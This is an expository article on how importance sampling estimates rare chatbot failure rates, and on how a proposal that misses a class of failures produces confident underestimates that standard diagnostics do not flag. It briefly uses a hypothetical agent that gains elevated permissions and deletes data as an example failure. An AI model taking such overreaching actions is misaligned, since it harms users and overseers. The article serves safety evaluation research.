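# Silent underestimation in importance sampling when the proposal misses failure regions

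## How reweighted estimates of chatbot failure rates work

Importance sampling estimates an average over one probability distribution using draws from another. Engineers use it to estimate the probability of rare failures, such as a beam bending past its safety limit, and researchers now apply it to language models. The failures that chatbot testers worry about most are rare, so a tester who picks conversations at random from ordinary use sees few or none. Importance sampling lets the tester run mostly conversations that look risky, record the failures, and then weight each one to match how often it would occur in real use. The resulting estimate is correct on average, provided the test conversations can reach every kind of failure. If they almost never reach one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample itself may contain no sign of the error.

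### The cost of counting

The deployment distribution, p, gives the probability of each conversation, or each model reply, in real use. Plain Monte Carlo draws cases from p and counts the failures. If a chatbot fails in 1 conversation out of 100,000, a million draws will contain about ten failures, which is enough for only a rough estimate. PyApprox's *Importance Sampling for Rare Events*, a software library tutorial, gives the relative standard error as about 1/√(nμ), where n is the number of draws and μ is the true failure probability. That is 32% for the million draws. Reducing it to 10% takes roughly 100/μ draws, or ten million conversations, and the tester has to generate and check every one.

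When failures are rare, small samples usually contain none. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small open model to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking timing information, then tested whether the training had made insecure code rarer. Two thousand sampled answers per model typically contained no failures. By the usual rule of thumb (no failures in n draws leaves a 95% upper limit near 3/n), this only shows that the rate is below about 0.15% for both the trained and untrained models. It took a few hundred thousand answers to tell the two apart.

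Rates this low still matter because chatbots answer so many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that, at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query means about one harmful output daily.

OpenAI uses plain Monte Carlo on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recorded ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, let an unreleased model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. Their analysis covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. They acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is roughly one in ten). For future work on such rare failures, they suggest skewing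 the sample towards failures and then correcting for the skew.

Skewing without the correction produces a number that is hard to interpret. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) tested six models with simulated drivers, and the share of failed conversations rose from 19.2% to 82.7% when the simulated drivers followed strategies meant to provoke failure. These strategies are a good way to find faults, but 82.7% is not a forecast for real drivers. Converting it into one requires knowing how much more often the simulated drivers behave provocatively than real ones do.

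### The estimator and its one condition

Write z for a single test case. Let f(z) equal 1 if the case is a failure and 0 if it is not; this is the failure indicator, and the cases with f(z) = 1 make up the failure region. The quantity to estimate is the total deployment probability of that region:

μ = Σ p(z) f(z)

The judge determines f(z). It can be very simple, like the parser Reichherzer and colleagues use to look for an insecure comparison in the code. Angell and colleagues use a language model fine-tuned to score harmfulness from 0 to 1, and count 0.75 or more as a failure. In either case, μ is the rate of failures according to the judge, which may differ from the rate a careful human would find.

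The proposal, q, is the distribution from which the tester actually draws. A risk-tilted proposal makes cases that look likely to fail more frequent than they are in deployment. Each drawn case gets an importance weight, w(z) = p(z)/q(z), and the estimate is the average of weight times failure indicator over the n draws:

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(zᵢ) f(zᵢ), with each zᵢ drawn from q

If a failure has a deployment probability of 1 in 100,000 and the proposal produces it 1 time in 100, its weight is 1/1,000. Ten thousand draws from the proposal contain about a hundred such failures. Their weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by ten thousand gives an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, which matches the deployment probability. Plain Monte Carlo would need about ten million draws, a thousand times as many, to produce a hundred failures.

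The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals μ. The proof takes two lines:

average of w(z) f(z) under q = Σ q(z) · [p(z)/q(z)] · f(z)

= Σ p(z) f(z) = μ

The q's cancel, but the first sum runs only over cases that q can produce, since the tester never draws the others. The second line therefore equals μ only if the first includes every failing case. This gives the support condition that q(z) must be above zero wherever a failure has p(z) above zero. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) states it in this form. Angell and colleagues set a stronger condition, that q be above zero for every output the deployed model can produce, harmful or not. The weaker condition is enough for the formula above, because a harmless case adds zero whether or not anybody draws it. The stronger one is necessary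 for a common variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, because harmless cases then count in the denominator.

The estimator is unbiased as long as the proposal gives a nonzero probability to every failure that can occur in deployment, even if that probability is one in a trillion. But a test of realistic size will almost certainly miss a failure that the proposal samples so rarely. Yang and colleagues use the term "under-coverage" for cases where the proposal gives a failure too little probability relative to its probability in deployment.

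### Tilting contexts and tilting replies

A chatbot test case has two parts. The context, c, is everything the model receives before it answers: the user's profile, facts remembered from earlier sessions, the conversation so far and the latest message. The reply, x, is what the model then writes, and because chatbots normally pick their words partly at random, the same context can lead to a safe reply on one occasion and a dangerous one on the next. The weight splits accordingly:

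w(c, x) = [p(c)/q(c)] × [p(x|c)/q(x|c)]

A tester can tilt either part. Whichever part stays as it is in deployment has a ratio of 1 and drops out.

Tilting replies means fixing the context and having a modified model that is more prone to the failure write the answer. The importance weight is easy to compute because language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with an explicit probability for each. The weight of a whole reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Small differences compound, so a proposal that makes each of 200 tokens 3% likelier makes the complete reply about 370 times likelier. The method of Reichherzer and colleagues requires the full next-token probabilities of two versions of the model on identical text, and that of Angell and colleagues requires the model's parameters. Developers have access to both, as does anyone working with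 an open-weight model, but an outside auditor with only a chat window does not.

The result also applies to only one context. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording of a query can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so estimating a deployment-wide rate also requires the distribution of contexts. For multi-turn conversations, they sketched an extension in which a simulated user responds to each reply. The simulated user behaves identically under p and q, so its probabilities cancel and only the ratios for the model's replies remain. Angell and colleagues left testing this extension to future work.

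When the tester tilts contexts instead, the deployed model answers as usual, but the tester changes which situations it faces. The tester doesn't need access to the model's internals but must know p(c)/q(c), which is hard to determine. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, studied a pure version of this problem in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, where the model always outputs its most probable next token, so all the randomness lies in the input. ARC could compute every weight because it had chosen input distributions with exact formulas, including strings of hexadecimal digits and English words drawn independently of one another. There is no such formula for real users, so nobody can write down the probability that a person has a 300-message history about gardening with one mention of a heart condition.

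Testers have two substitutes. One is a user simulator, typically a language model that plays the user, perhaps from a randomly drawn profile. If the tester draws the profiles with known probabilities and leaves the simulator otherwise unchanged, the weight is the ratio of the profile probabilities. The estimate then describes the simulator's users, and the choice of simulator can matter a great deal. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated travellers, a persona called the concise planner voiced 8.6% of its needs when GPT-6 Luna played it and 67.1% when GPT-5.6 Sol did, though the second figure comes from a run with only one assistant. *DIAL* (2025) describes a sensible check, comparing how often problems appear in simulated and real conversations.

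The other substitute is a log of real use, which spares the tester from having to model users. If the log holds N histories and represents deployment, each history has p = 1/N, and q is the probability the tester assigned to drawing it. The weight is p/q, so a history made fifty times more likely than average has a weight of 1/50, and one made ten times less likely has a weight of 10.

Pinterest measures policy-violating content this way every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, draw social-media posts with a probability proportional to views times a risk score, have a language model label them, and divide by the draw probability. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. The same arithmetic applies to chatbot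 conversations. A developer could draw logged conversations by risk score, regenerate the next reply as Williams and colleagues do, and reweight. However, this method cannot draw situations that have never occurred in the log.

### Where the tilt comes from

To sample failures more often, a tester needs some idea of where they are before finding most of them. One source is a risk score from an existing safety classifier, as at Pinterest, trained on content that people had already labeled risky. Dobi and colleagues add a small constant to every score so that every item in the log has a nonzero chance of being drawn. This satisfies the support condition but does little to make low-scoring items common in the sample.

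A proposal can also be built from past failures. The PyApprox tutorial runs 2,000 plain draws on a model of a beam, takes the average position of the draws that failed, and centres the proposal there. For chatbots, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real user prompts that previously led a model to misbehave, could be used in a similar way, though OpenAI uses them as a stress test, without weights. A proposal built on such a collection will be good at producing similar failures, but kinds of failure that nobody has caught yet contribute nothing to it.

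To sample replies, researchers usually use a model pushed towards unsafe behaviour. Angell and colleagues measure how the model's internal activity differs between safe and unsafe examples, then add that difference while the model writes. Reichherzer and colleagues instead reverse the change that safety training made to the model's token probabilities, which requires no examples but shifts the model only towards what that training suppressed. They report that code failures can take several forms and that the reversal does not always produce all of them.

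Yang and colleagues train a proposal to favor outputs that trigger a search signal, which is easier to compute than the failure itself. For an AI agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, the signal might be the presence of a delete command. This signal also flags harmless deletion attempts made without elevated permissions, which wastes draws but does little other damage. They explain that a signal that misses some of the real failures is much worse, because training then moves probability away from those failures, and the penalty used to keep the proposal close to the original model cannot restore it.

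Each of these recipes relies on someone's prior idea of what danger looks like. Depending on the recipe, that idea comes from the people who labelled the classifier's training data, the reviewers who collected past failures, or the researchers who chose the unsafe examples or the search signal. The weights correct for how strongly a tester acted on that idea, but they cannot supply cases that it left out.

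### Two classes of failure

An assistant that remembers its users over months might have two classes of failure. Class A failures happen in histories with an openly risky topic, such as self-harm, weapons or drug doses, where the assistant occasionally gives an answer it should have refused. Class B failures happen in long, ordinary-looking histories where a detail mentioned much earlier makes routine advice dangerous. For example, a user says in March that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner. In June, after a few hundred messages about recipes and work, she asks what to take for a sore back, and the assistant suggests ibuprofen, which raises the risk of serious bleeding when taken with warfarin.

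A classifier trained on risky topics will score the class A histories high and the class B histories about as low as any other chat about back pain. Collections of past failures probably also favor class A, since a reviewer who reads only the last few messages of a class B conversation sees nothing wrong with them. Tilting the replies doesn't help either, because the tester chooses the context first, and nobody has a reason to choose a class B history. A proposal built from these materials will produce class A often and class B almost never. Class B is then a missed region, which is a part of the failure region to which the proposal gives zero or almost zero probability, however often it occurs in deployment.

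## Mathematical results: how a missed region lowers the estimate

If the proposal gives class B zero probability, the estimator is biased by an amount that is easy to calculate. If the probability is tiny but positive, the estimator is unbiased. However, a developer usually runs the test only once, and the estimate from that run will almost certainly be as low as if the probability were zero.

### A region the proposal cannot reach

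Write M for the set of failures that can occur in deployment but have q(z) = 0. The tester never draws them, so the average of the estimator leaves them out:

average of estimate = Σ p(z) f(z), over all z outside M

= μ − p(M)

The estimate is therefore too low, on average, by exactly the deployment probability of the missed region. This bias doesn't depend on the number of draws. A larger test reduces only the standard error, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

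A tester can create this situation by accident. Sampling only logged conversations that a classifier has flagged gives every unflagged conversation a proposal probability of zero. Writing test conversations from a fixed list of risky topics likewise excludes any failures that occur outside those topics.

### A region the proposal almost never reaches

Suppose that the two classes of failure from the previous section have these probabilities, and that all cases within a class have the same importance weight:

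| | Deployment probability | Proposal probability | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A (openly risky topics) | 8 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |
| Class B (dangerous advice in ordinary-looking histories) | 12 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,200 |

The true failure rate is 20 in 100,000, and class B accounts for 60% of it. The tester makes 10,000 draws, each with a 10⁻⁷ chance of belonging to class B. The chance that none of them does is (1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,000, or about 99.9%.

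In a run without class B, about 4,000 draws are class A failures. Each has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is 4,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.00008, or 8 in 100,000. The number of class A failures has a standard deviation of about 49 across runs, which gives a standard error of about 0.1 in 100,000. The tester would report a 95% interval of roughly 7.8 to 8.2 in 100,000. The true rate is more than 120 standard errors above the estimate.

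About one run in 1,000 does include a class B failure. Its weight of 1,200, divided by 10,000 draws, adds 0.12 to the estimate. The tester then reports a failure rate of 12%, which is 600 times the truth. These rare runs are what make the estimator unbiased:

0.999 × 0.00008 + 0.001 × 0.12008 ≈ 0.00008 + 0.00012 = 0.0002

The true standard error follows from the variance of a single draw, which is very nearly the average of the squared weighted result:

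0.4 × 0.0002² + 10⁻⁷ × 1,200² = 0.000000016 + 0.144

Class B accounts for nearly all of the variance. Dividing the variance by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a true standard error of about 0.0038, or 380 in 100,000. This is 19 times the failure rate and almost 4,000 times the standard error estimated from a typical run.

In practice, the average might be wrong even over thousands of tests. A developer who got 12% for an assistant that seldom fails would suspect a bug and run the test again. If every developer does this, the results they keep average about 8 in 100,000.

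For any region M with a small proposal probability ε, the chance of missing it in n draws is about e^(−nε), and a single hit adds p(M)/(nε) to the estimate. When nε is far below 1, the estimate is therefore either too low or much too high. The table shows the effect of increasing n in the example.

| Draws | Chance of no class B draw | Typical estimate with none | Typical estimate with exactly one |
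|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.00008 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 99.0% | 0.00008 | 0.012 |
| 1 million | 90.5% | 0.00008 | 0.0013 |
| 10 million | 36.8% | 0.00008 | 0.0002 |

A run with one class B failure gives the right answer only if it has around 10 million draws, and more than a third of runs of that size contain no class B failures. Reducing the true standard error to 10% of the failure rate would take about 360 million draws with this importance sampling proposal, compared with about 500,000 with plain Monte Carlo.

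### A theorem about two tails

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that this can happen with a continuous input. Their motivation was the safety testing of self-driving cars, where a tester can run the system but can't work out from its design where all the failures are.

In their example, the input X has a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if X is at least γ or at most −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The failure region therefore consists of two tails. The tester knows only about the upper one and draws from a normal distribution centred on γ, also with standard deviation 1. The importance weight of a draw x is

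w(x) = exp(−γx + γ²/2)

Larger values of γ make failure rarer. The theorem has two parts:

1. The average squared weighted result, divided by μ², grows exponentially in γ. By the usual variance criterion, the tester would need exponentially many draws.
2. If the number of draws n grows only polynomially in γ, the estimate will probably be close to the probability of the upper tail alone. The chance that it differs from that value by more than a fraction ε is at most of order γ/(nε²). The sample's own version of the ratio in part 1 is also small: it exceeds a bound of order γ with a probability of at most order γ/(nε²).

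The second part describes what the tester sees, namely a stable estimate with a small reported error that leaves out the lower tail.

A draw from the proposal reaches the lower tail only if it falls at least (1 + k)γ standard deviations below the proposal's mean. The probability of this shrinks roughly like exp(−(1 + k)²γ²/2), so a polynomial number of draws will almost certainly not include one. All the failures in the sample then come from the upper tail, where the weights are at most exp(−γ²/2) and importance sampling works well. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average can stray far from its expected value, gives the bound of order γ/(nε²). The exponential growth in part 1 comes from the rare lower-tail draws, which have a weight of exp(kγ² + γ²/2) at the edge of that tail.

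With γ = 4 and k = 0.9, the system fails above 4 or below −3.6. The upper tail has a probability of about 0.000032 and the lower tail about 0.00016, for a total of about 0.00019. With 10,000 draws, half of which land in the upper tail, the tester reports about 0.000032, a sixth of the true value, with a standard error of about 2%. A draw lands in the lower tail with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and its weight is at least 5 billion, so a single such draw would raise the estimate above 500,000. Because the true standard error accounts for these rare draws, it is about 24.

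*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter version of the theorem with a weaker second part. It bounds the sample ratio only by order n², which isn't enough to show that the reported error looks small. When results are zero or positive, the ratio can never exceed n, so it meets the n² bound even if the reported error is enormous. The longer version's bound of order γ does support the argument.

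### Rare events that can happen in more than one way

Researchers had described this problem by the 1990s. Engineers and statisticians often choose a proposal using large deviations theory, which describes how quickly the probabilities of rare events shrink and identifies the most likely way for each event to occur. The standard recipe shifts the proposal towards that way. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed cases where this recipe fails badly. As the event becomes rarer, the variance shrinks more slowly than that of plain Monte Carlo in some cases, and grows or is infinite in others. In all their examples, the rare event can happen in more than one way, and the recipe neglects the less likely ways.

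In the two-tailed example with k above 1, the missed tail adds roughly exp(γ²[1 − (k − 1)²/2]) to the variance of a single draw. If k is below about 2.4, the bracketed term is positive and the variance grows as failure becomes rarer. Between about 2.4 and 2.7, the variance shrinks, but more slowly than that of plain Monte Carlo, which falls like exp(−γ²/2). Between about 2.7 and 3, importance sampling has lower variance than plain Monte Carlo, but its variance still shrinks more slowly than μ², so the relative error keeps growing. Above 3, the missed tail has a negligible effect even on the variance, which is why the theorem stops there.

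*Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* (2020) draws on Glasserman and Wang's work to warn against the widely held idea that a proposal is good if it makes the rare event typical. In the running example, 40% of the proposal's draws are failures, compared with 0.02% in deployment, so the tester collects 2,000 times as many failures as plain Monte Carlo would. Yet the true standard error is 27 times larger than plain Monte Carlo's with the same number of draws. *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* (2007) also cites Glasserman and Wang's cases as ones where importance sampling can do much worse than direct simulation.

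A variance can be infinite without the sample showing it. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) analyses a correction term whose second moment (the average of its square) is infinite because of extreme values of an auxiliary variable. These values lie about 2r/√ε standard deviations from the variable's mean, where r and ε are parameters of the problem. With r = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 20 standard deviations. A sample of moderate size will almost certainly contain no such value, so the variance computed from it looks ordinary.

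### When a missed region does little harm

An estimate can be good even when its variance is huge. In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), Bai, Huang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the two-tailed theorem, argue that researchers have worried too much about covering every part of the failure region. A dominating point is the most likely way to fail within one part of that region. The traditional advice is to include all dominating points in the proposal, because a stray draw near a missing one would have an enormous weight. Bai and colleagues reply that the estimate will be fine if such a draw is unlikely in any realistic test and the part of the failure region it represents is a negligible share of the total.

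They therefore propose a criterion called probabilistic efficiency, which ignores the variance. It requires the estimate to be close to the truth with high probability, from a number of draws that grows only moderately as the event becomes rarer. They show that, under standard large-deviations conditions, a proposal can meet this criterion by covering only the most significant dominating points.

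Changing k from 0.9 to 1.5 in the two-tailed example illustrates their point. The system now fails above 4 or below −6. The missed tail has a probability of about one in a billion, so leaving it out lowers the estimate by about 0.003%, far less than the ordinary sampling error. The true standard error is still about 4.5, more than 100,000 times the probability being estimated. An estimator that would give the right answer in practice therefore looks useless when judged by its variance.

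The two-tailed theorem is consistent with the criterion of Bai and colleagues because the two concern different questions. The size of the underestimate depends on the missed region's share of the deployment failures. At k = 1 the tails are equally likely and the tester reports half the true failure probability, and below 1 the missed tail is the more likely one. The argument of Bai and colleagues therefore helps a tester who has good reason to think that the proposal covers the most likely failures. In an engineering model with a known input distribution, an optimiser can search for the most likely failure point. A chatbot tester has no comparable way to show that class B is rarer than class A, because class B's frequency is part of what the test is meant to measure. Bai and colleagues also warn about underestimation, and they consider the older criteria safer when it is feasible to find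 all the dominating points.

In *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, Choi and Glynn (2025) note that building a proposal that satisfies the older criteria is often difficult. They study how the estimator behaves when the proposal is not optimal.

### How many draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, also look past the variance and ask how many draws it takes to make the error itself small. Their answer uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

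D(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log[p(z)/q(z)]

This is the average logarithm of the importance weight when the cases come from deployment. It is zero if p and q are identical, and infinite if q gives zero probability to something that can happen under p.

To estimate a failure rate, only the failures need good coverage. Write p_F for the distribution of failures in deployment, so that p_F(z) = p(z)/μ for a failing case and zero for any other. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the number of draws required for an estimate close to μ in relative terms is roughly

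exp(D(p_F‖q))

provided that log[p_F(z)/q(z)] is usually close to its average over the failures. With far more draws than this, the estimate is close to the truth. With far fewer, it is unlikely to reach even, say, 90% of the truth. So the theorem also gives the direction of the error, since too few draws lead to an estimate that is too low.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives an intuitive reason for the exponential. Importance sampling starts with n equally weighted draws and reweights them to imitate the target distribution. The most extreme reweighting puts all the weight on a single draw, which gives a divergence of log n from equal weights. If the target's divergence from the proposal is larger than log n, no reweighting of n draws can match it, so n has to be at least about the exponential of the divergence.

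The direction of the divergence matters. D(p_F‖q) averages over failures as they happen in deployment, so a common failure that the proposal rarely produces makes it large. In the running example, 40% of deployment failures belong to class A and 60% to class B, which gives

D(p_F‖q) = 0.4 × log(0.4/0.4) + 0.6 × log(0.6/10⁻⁷) ≈ 9.4

Class B accounts for all of it. The reverse divergence averages over the failures that the proposal produces, and almost none of those belong to class B. When both distributions are restricted to failures, the reverse divergence is about 0.9, and it would stay there even if the proposal gave class B zero probability. A tester who used it to judge a proposal would see hardly any sign of the missing class. Sanz-Alonso argues that an asymmetric measure suits importance sampling in general because the proposal must cover the target but need not be covered by it.

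In the running example, the formula gives too small a sample size. It gives the exponential of 9.4, or about 12,000, which is only slightly more than the tester's 10,000 draws, but 12,000 draws have only about a 0.1% chance of including a class B failure. The formula fails because its proviso doesn't hold. The log ratio is 0 for every class A failure and about 15.6 for every class B failure, so it is never close to its average of 9.4.

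Applying the formula to each class separately gives a better answer of two or three draws for class A and 10 million for class B, which agrees with the table above. A single divergence for all failures can fail to reveal a badly covered class when another is well covered, but calculating a divergence for each class requires knowing that the class exists. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge a related difficulty, that testers use importance sampling because they don't understand the target distribution well enough to calculate such quantities. They also prove that the variance computed from the sample is an unreliable substitute.

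### Why long conversations make it worse

When a tester tilts the model's replies, the token ratios can also compound to make failures the tester didn't have in mind much rarer. The probabilities for the next token add up to 1, so a proposal that makes some continuations more likely makes others less likely. Suppose a model pushed towards openly harmful replies makes each token of a different kind of dangerous reply slightly less likely, with a ratio p/q of 1.05. The importance weight is about 17,000 after 200 tokens and about 300 million after 400, and the proposal produces that kind of reply less often than deployment does by the same factor.

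Weights also multiply over turns. If the proposal halves the probability of the relevant behaviour at each of ten turns, the weight of the whole conversation is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This is close to the weight of 1,200 for class B in the running example.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a whole conversation is the sum of the average divergences added by its tokens. The required number of draws depends on the exponential of that sum, so it grows exponentially with length. If each token adds 0.05, a conversation of 200 tokens needs about 22,000 draws, and one of 400 tokens needs about 485 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis work through a simple version with coin tosses. Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and the proposal is a fair coin. Their formula gives about 7 sequences for 100 tosses and about 560 million for 1,000 tosses. These figures are rough because the weights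 vary between sequences. Still, the formula suits this example better than classes A and B, since the log weight is a sum of many independent terms and stays relatively close to its average. A calculation based on variance would give about 10¹⁷ sequences for 1,000 tosses.

Long sequences are a particular problem when the failure region has separate parts. Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, writes the weight of a sample of m independent steps as exp(−mD) × exp(−mΔ). The proposal is the distribution in the failure region closest to deployment, D is its divergence from deployment, and Δ measures how far the observed steps lie beyond the edge of the region the proposal aims at. If the failure region is convex, meaning that any mixture of two failing distributions also fails, Δ is never negative for a failure and the weights stay small.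 If the region has separate parts, Δ can be negative enough in a part the proposal doesn't aim at that the weight there grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The two-tailed example fits this description. Its case of γ = 4 and k = 0.9 is equivalent to averaging 100 standard normal steps, with failure if the average is above 0.4 or below −0.36. If the number of steps doubles to 200 and those limits stay the same, both tails become less likely, but the upper one shrinks faster. A tester who covers only the upper tail then reports about 1/24 of the true failure probability instead of 1/6. The weight of a draw at the edge of the missed tail rises from about 5 billion to about 3 × 10¹⁹. *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* describes the same kind of accumulation, where exponentially large factors can make the estimator's second moment diverge as the sequence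 gets longer.

Conversation length matters less when the tester tilts only the choice of logged history or user profile, because that choice contributes a single ratio to the weight however long the conversation is. If the tester also changes how the simulated user behaves at every turn, for example by making each message more provocative than a real user's would be, each altered message multiplies the weight by another ratio. After enough turns, the proposal may hardly ever produce the calm, ordinary conversations in which class B failures occur.

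## Why the standard error and other checks give no warning

Two assistants could behave identically except that only one handles class B histories safely. Suppose a tester runs the same 10,000 draws on both. In 99.9% of such tests, no draw belongs to class B, so the conversations, weights and judge's verdicts are the same for both assistants. Any check calculated from those data must give the same result for both. The check can therefore flag the unsafe assistant at most 0.1 percentage points more often than the safe one. For n draws and a missed region with proposal probability ε, the limit is about nε.

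The usual checks can still find other problems, and a tester should know which ones.

### Standard error, effective sample size and largest weight

Harmless cases have a total probability of 0.9998 in deployment and about 0.6 under the proposal, so their average weight is about 1.67. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they all have that weight. Three common checks then give these results for 10,000 draws:

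| Check | No class B draw (99.9% of runs) | One class B draw (0.1% of runs) | Exact value, from p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.1 in 100,000 | 12,000 in 100,000 | 380 in 100,000 |
| Effective sample size, all draws | 6,000 | 86 | 5,500 |
| Effective sample size, failing draws, as a share of their number | 100% | 0.025% | 0.00007% |
| Largest weight, as a share of all weight | 0.02% | 11% | 0.03% (average over runs) |

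The tester estimates the standard error from the weighted results:

standard error = √[ (1/n²) Σ w(zᵢ)² f(zᵢ) − estimate²/n ]

The standard error measures how much the results in the sample vary, and in a typical run all of that variation comes from the number of class A failures.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted draws that would carry about as much information as the weighted ones:

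effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates. When calculated over all draws, it is a poor guide to a rare failure rate because harmless cases carry nearly all the weight. Its exact value in the example is 5,500, so even a tester who could calculate that value would see nothing alarming.

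The effective sample size can also be low when the estimate is accurate. In the two-tailed example of Arief and colleagues, where the system fails above 4 or below −3.6, the effective sample size over all 10,000 draws is typically well under 100. It would be just as low if the system failed only above 4, and the estimate would then be accurate to about 2%. The low value comes from draws near zero, which the proposal rarely produces and which don't affect the estimate because they aren't failures.

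Restricting both sums to failing draws removes this problem. The result shows how evenly the proposal covers the failures in the sample, so it would reveal, for example, if three long replies accounted for most of the estimate. In the running example, every failing draw has the same weight, so the check gives a perfect score. In the two-tailed example, it gives about 36%, which also looks respectable even though the estimate is only a sixth of the true value.

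Repeating the whole test doesn't help much either. In 100 repetitions, there is a 90% chance that every estimate is near 8 in 100,000. Markov chain methods, which explore cases by making small random changes, have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues report that such chains can satisfy the standard Gelman–Rubin test, which compares variation between and within chains, without recording any failures.

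### Chatterjee and Diaconis on convergence tests

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that it is unsound to stop drawing once the estimated variance falls below some tolerance, which is a common way to decide whether a test is large enough. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will be below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This sample size is the same for every target, every proposal and every function whose root-mean-square value under the target is at most 1, although the number of draws needed for a good estimate can be arbitrarily large.

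Their limit on that sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is an objection in principle. They also give a more practical example. The target is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the proposal uses a fair coin. The quantity to estimate is the total probability of the target, which is 1. The estimated standard deviation stays fairly small as the sample grows to a million draws, but comparing the estimate with the known answer shows that this standard deviation is misleading. It is small because most draws have weights close to zero, and a sample of tiny weights has a tiny variance.

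Chatterjee and Diaconis explain that earlier results in favour of the variance test proved only that the estimated variance is small when the estimate is accurate. It doesn't follow that the estimate is accurate when the estimated variance is small. They expect estimates of the Kullback–Leibler divergence to have similar problems, since any diagnostic that is itself an importance sampling estimate needs the same coverage as the estimate it checks.

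Their alternative is the largest weight divided by the sum of the weights, averaged over repeated samples of the same size:

qₙ = average of [ max wᵢ / Σ wᵢ ]

They suggest accepting a sample size once qₙ is below a threshold such as 0.01. The ratio always lies between 0 and 1, so the tester can estimate its average reliably by repeating the sampling (they used 500 repetitions for each sample size in the coin example).

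Checking qₙ works well when the weights rise gradually towards the cases that matter most. If the sample is too small to reach those cases, the few draws that come closest have much larger weights than the rest, so qₙ stays high. Chatterjee and Diaconis tried it on random paths that cross a 10 × 10 grid without visiting any point twice. qₙ was above 0.2 with 1,000 paths, began to drop noticeably around 10,000 and was negligible by 100,000. Long replies from a tilted model may behave like this, because their log weights are sums of many small terms.

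The qₙ check doesn't work when there is a gap between the cases the proposal produces and the cases it misses. Chatterjee and Diaconis themselves give a counterexample. The proposal picks one of N points uniformly at random, and the target puts slightly more than half its probability on the last point and spreads the rest evenly. Every other point has a weight of 1/2. A sample much smaller than N will probably not include the last point, so all its weights are equal and qₙ is small, even though the sample misses more than half of the target's probability. Classes A and B have the same structure. In the running example, qₙ is about 0.0003, far below the threshold.

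### The shape of the tail

The Pareto check differs from the others in that it extrapolates to weights larger than any in the sample. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights. Its density for a weight y above a threshold u is

(1/σ) × [1 + k(y − u)/σ]^(−1/k − 1)

where σ sets the scale and k sets how heavy the tail is. (This k has nothing to do with the k in the two-tailed example.) The method uses the largest M weights, with M the smaller of n/5 and 3√n, which is 300 for 10,000 draws.

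The fitted value, k̂, indicates how quickly the estimate will settle. If k is above 1/2, the weights have infinite variance, and if it is 1 or more, even their mean doesn't exist. Vehtari and colleagues found in simulations that estimates remained usable up to a k̂ of about 0.7, and they recommend a warning above that. In *Yes, but Did It Work?*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) interpret k̂ as a measure of how far the target diverges from the proposal, and a negative value as predicting that the weights have an upper limit.

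When the tail is smooth, the tester can use the shape of the moderately large weights to anticipate the very large ones. The shape is therefore more useful than the sample variance, which is always finite in a finite sample. Vehtari and colleagues demonstrate this with two exponential distributions whose weights have infinite variance. In their example, plain importance sampling estimates still jump suddenly after 100,000 draws.

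The extrapolation assumes that the unseen weights continue the pattern of the seen ones. In the running example, the 300 largest weights all belong to harmless cases and are all about 1.67, so there is no tail to fit. If they varied a little below a firm ceiling, k̂ would probably be negative, which is the best possible result. These weights give no sign that another class of conversations has a weight of 1,200. Even the true k would not reveal it, because the weights never exceed 1,200 and their variance and all higher moments are therefore finite.

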